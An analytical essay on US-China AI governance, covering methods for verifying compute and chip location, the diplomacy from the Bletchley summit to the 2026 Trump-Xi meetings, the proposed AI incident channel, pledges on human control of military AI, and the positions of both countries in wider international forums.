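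The verification methods that are ready now tend to be the most intrusive. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware methods and finds that on-site inspection and basic power monitoring are usable today. Methods that could prove how much training took place while revealing less, such as tamper-resistant counters on the chips, still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that such on-chip methods would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) is more optimistic, arguing that governments could verify many agreements without speculative advances, some of them with existing hardware. The two positions are compatible if governments accept inspectors inside their data centres, but rivals find this hardest to accept.

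Location is easier to check. A chip answers a coded message from a computer whose position is known, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a 2026 IAPS paper, proposes using this method to enforce American chip controls and thereby testing it for future international agreements. Money spent on the rivalry might thus produce tools that cooperation needs, although Beijing would have good reason to distrust a system Washington built to keep chips out of China.

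Other work aims to develop equipment that neither side has to take on trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a device that would record the data entering and leaving a cluster so that it could be checked later. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot system that would check declared work by rerunning it. Amodo, which also hosted the chip in Kimpson's experiment, builds such hardware and so has a commercial interest in the idea.

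Chinese and Western researchers have already studied verification together. Their paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), examines what the two countries could and could not do jointly. This is modest but direct evidence for the high rating that Bucknall and colleagues gave this area, though the two papers share two authors.

Limits on research would be much harder to verify than limits on chips, because a new training method can exist only in a few people's heads. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such limits, including whistleblowers, automated reviews of computer code and sting operations. A government that hesitates to let a rival's inspectors count its chips is unlikely to let them run sting operations on its scientists.

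## AI diplomacy between rivals since 2023

AI diplomacy between the United States and China since 2023 has consisted of shared declarations, a dialogue and a promise to set up a channel for AI incidents. No agreement the two governments have announced lets either inspect the other's AI. None of these steps is a treaty, so either government could abandon them without breaking international law.

### From Bletchley to Lima

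Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and called for joint work to understand the risks. The declaration imposed no obligations. On the second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with leading companies that states should help test new models. Several governments then founded safety institutes, and Bengio and colleagues began the series of scientific reports that the summit had commissioned.

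American and Chinese officials held their first meeting devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks six months earlier in California. The delegations exchanged views for a day and issued no joint statement. The White House called the talks candid and constructive, but said the Americans had raised China's misuse of AI. China's foreign ministry said its side had taken a stern position on American restrictions. On the day of the talks, Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese semiconductors and electric cars. The two governments did not hold a second round while he was in office.

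The United States and China found it easier to cooperate at the United Nations. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop AI. Each government co-sponsored the other's resolution. Neither resolution is binding or requires the two countries to work together.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported the pledge in similar terms. It included no means of verification and changed nothing for the United States, whose 2022 nuclear policy already kept a human "in the loop". For China, it was a clearer public commitment than before. Two weeks later, Washington tightened its chip controls again, and Beijing responded by banning exports to the United States of several metals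 used in electronics. The pledge survived that dispute, but neither side wanted to give AI control of its nuclear weapons anyway.

### Three summits in 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists 200 Boeing aircraft, farm purchases and rare earths but does not mention AI. The leaders had discussed AI, though accounts differ on how far they got. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes an agreement to launch talks between the governments, while Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides discussed a dialogue without formalising it.

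The summit also created boards to manage trade and investment. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* points out that the trade board appears to cover only "non-sensitive goods", so AI, advanced chips and export controls would have to be handled elsewhere. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) was more hopeful that the meeting had brought AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue.

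Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, for talks in New York on 20 September, and told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. At the Washington summit later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to set up both the dialogue and a channel for incidents.

Bessent says the two governments went on to discuss military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their accounts of that meeting and the earlier ones differ.

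| Occasion | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | The Americans raised China's misuse of AI | China objected to American restrictions |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The fact sheet does not mention AI | A foreign ministry spokesman spoke of AI talks that would serve human progress |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November" | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November" |
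| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans must be involved in military decisions, according to Bessent | AI must always remain under human control, with no mention of military decisions |

Trump started the dispute over what to call AI. He thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the White House said that both countries had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead. China's official list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. The wording could matter because the American fact sheet promises a channel for "SI incidents". Nobody has yet built a superintelligence in the usual sense, so an official who took the phrase literally would have no incidents to report. The two sides could easily avoid this problem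 by defining an incident, but it isn't clear that they have.

Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that nobody knew what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. What a warning should contain therefore remains unsettled, at least in public.

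Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, nevertheless told Lim and Kok that the channel would be a step forward because both sides would only have to admit they are vulnerable, not trust each other first. This is close to Palme's idea of common security. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, agreed that the channel would be easy to set up but doubted that the two governments would use it well. He also pointed out that it excludes private companies, which build the models and would usually learn of an accident first. Earlier hotlines give some reason for doubt. After American planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, officials in Washington could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

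It is also unclear whether the dialogue met again in November, as planned. On 17 November, two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes described the session as still due. Yonhap had interpreted the American wording about the session as a reference to the Shenzhen summit itself. The Chinese readout of that summit mentions AI only as one topic of the presidents' conversation, which lasted about an hour and also covered trade, drugs and Taiwan. If that conversation was the promised session, the dialogue has consisted of one working-level meeting and a brief exchange between the presidents.

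### What the leaders agreed about military AI

According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a Xinhua readout carried by Guangming Online, Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", but it is unclear from the readout whether the plan will include AI.

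Bessent announced the military agreement on CNBC the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing its target and an automatic gun that shoots down missiles faster than a sailor could react, but the second would cover almost nothing that armed forces do by machine today, because presidents and generals still decide when to start a war.

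The difference between Bessent's two versions matters because the first would be stricter than existing American policy and the second much looser. A Pentagon directive from 2012, updated in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person does not always have to approve each shot. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

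The evidence for the new pledge is weaker than for the 2024 nuclear pledge, which appeared in both governments' accounts. China's silence does not prove that Bessent was wrong, since Xi's general statement about human control is consistent with either version and Beijing may have preferred the wider principle. But both governments had passed up an easy chance to say something similar in February 2026, when 35 other countries at a conference on military AI in Spain signed a non-binding declaration affirming human responsibility for AI weapons.

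On the day of their Shenzhen meeting, Trump and Xi also issued a "peace declaration" with President Putin of Russia. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the three promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Putin said that the declaration would not force anyone to comply. The nuclear dialogue, if it ever starts, would be the natural place to make the Lima pledge more exact.

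### The conflict that went on alongside

Each round of talks in the autumn of 2026 followed an American move against China's AI industry. On 8 September the National Security Agency and two other agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. Lim and Kok report that Beijing called the accusation groundless, but He Lifeng still met Bessent twelve days later.

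On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also covered data centres outside China where Chinese customers rent computing power. Renting had allowed Chinese companies to get around the export controls by training models on chips in other countries. Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip that Chinese companies could buy under licence, though Bessent said they were ordering few while China tried to build its own.

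These curbs came during a spying scandal around Nvidia, so Washington may have timed them in response to the scandal rather than to put pressure on the summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the leaders hugging at the airport and speaking warmly in public. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the curbs to test that goodwill.

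Bessent thinks competition and cooperation can go on side by side. In the same interview he said that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the rivalry would not affect the agreement on military AI. No other American official in this record has come as close to saying that AI governance can be kept out of the rivalry, but the promise he was describing does not require either side to give anything up.

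Each side also tells its own public that the other agreed to talk out of weakness. Bessent said in May that Beijing wanted to talk because it was behind. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was pulling ahead. Such claims help leaders win domestic support for a meeting, but they make concessions harder.

### Who signs what in the wider forums

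The Trump administration will discuss AI with China but rejects global rules for it. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected international bodies' efforts at "centralized control and global governance of AI". He repeated the point at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Trump is less consistent. In the same week as Kratsios's Security Council speech, he told the General Assembly that he wanted an AI system to help verify compliance with the ban on biological weapons.

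| Text or decision | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris AI summit statement, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed |
| Declaration on military AI in Spain, February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| UN vote to appoint a scientific panel, February 2026 | Against | In favour |
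| New Delhi AI summit declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |

None of the signed texts is legally binding. The United States and China both signed at Bletchley and in New Delhi, where the declaration's call for secure and trustworthy AI was broad enough to fit almost any policy. The splits in the table partly reflect the change of US administration, since Biden's officials signed in Seoul and Trump's refused in Paris.

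The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel can assess evidence on civilian AI but cannot make rules. When the Assembly appointed its members, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026. António Guterres's call in November for a framework within a year is not binding, and a framework without the United States would not cover most of the leading developers.

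Meanwhile, China has been building a forum it can lead. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025, and a year later China launched an AI body at a conference in Shanghai. According to Asia Times, 28 countries, mostly from the Global South, formed AI partnerships with China at that conference. These arrangements may spread useful technology, but the United States is unlikely to accept safety rules from a body that China founded, just as China would not accept them from a group of American allies.

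France tried a smaller group on 9 November 2026, when six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, though Google and Meta did not. OpenAI's and Anthropic's signatures may matter more than the governments', because most warnings have to start with a company. No such commitment yet covers China's leading developers.

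On paper, the G20 is the most promising of the wider forums because it includes the United States, China and most other large economies. Its members endorsed non-binding AI principles in 2019. Turobov's study of nine years of G20 texts found that members had deliberately shielded AI governance from their rivalry. It is the best evidence that this can work among many states.

Its weakness is that it relies on G20 communiqués, which members adopt by consensus, so officials cut whatever any one of them objects to. A communiqué that omits disputes over chips may show that governments protected AI governance from those disputes, or only that they left out everything contentious. The word "deliberately" also requires evidence of what negotiators intended, such as drafts or interviews, which a finished communiqué does not provide. The principles that remain are also too general to conflict with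 anyone's plans for frontier models.

The American presidency of the G20 in 2026 has been a harder test. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cites sources who said that Washington had hollowed out the agenda and saw the summit mainly as a setting for Trump and Xi. According to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026), Trump said on 5 December that Xi would attend the summit on 14 and 15 December.

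Britain hopes to reverse this when it takes over the presidency in 2027. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, according to the prime minister's office. It is still only a proposal. Independent checks would be the binding part, so Washington and Beijing have the most reason to weaken them.

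### Whether the agreements have changed anything

Both countries compete over AI more intensely than they did in 2023, so nothing in this record suggests that AI governance has been kept out of their rivalry. The pledges on nuclear weapons and military decisions point towards bounded rivalry, but a pledge only limits rivalry if it stops a government from doing something it wants to do. The nuclear pledge does not do this, and nobody outside the two governments can tell whether the military pledge does.

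The record better fits the view that AI talks can be insulated from rivalry. The September talks survived the accusations of model theft, and the Shenzhen meeting survived the new chip curbs. By contrast, a 2024 meeting in Geneva did not lead to a second round. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability last (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

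But the arrangement is less insulated from trade disputes than it looks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman's statement that the first dialogue took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. The talks on escaped AI agents are therefore part of the same process as the talks on soybeans and tariffs. This helps because the trade teams meet often and have their presidents' attention, but it also means that a breakdown over tariffs could stop the AI talks too. Palme's commission warned against this kind of linkage. Much also depends on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

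The agreements have changed how often officials meet, and perhaps whom they would call in an emergency, but there is no public sign that either government has altered a weapon, delayed a model or relaxed an export rule because of them. That is a lot to expect of a channel only ten weeks old, and a successful warning might stay secret. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December were a danger to both countries and an obvious occasion for a warning. Washington may have warned Beijing privately, but if it did not, the channel went unused.

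The AI dialogue may soon face a better test of whether it can survive a downturn in relations. The tariff truce between the United States and China expires on 10 January 2027, and its fate appears to depend on Trump and Xi's meeting in Miami, according to AsiaOne. If the truce collapses and the AI dialogue continues, the two governments will have kept at least one part of AI governance out of their rivalry while relations were bad.
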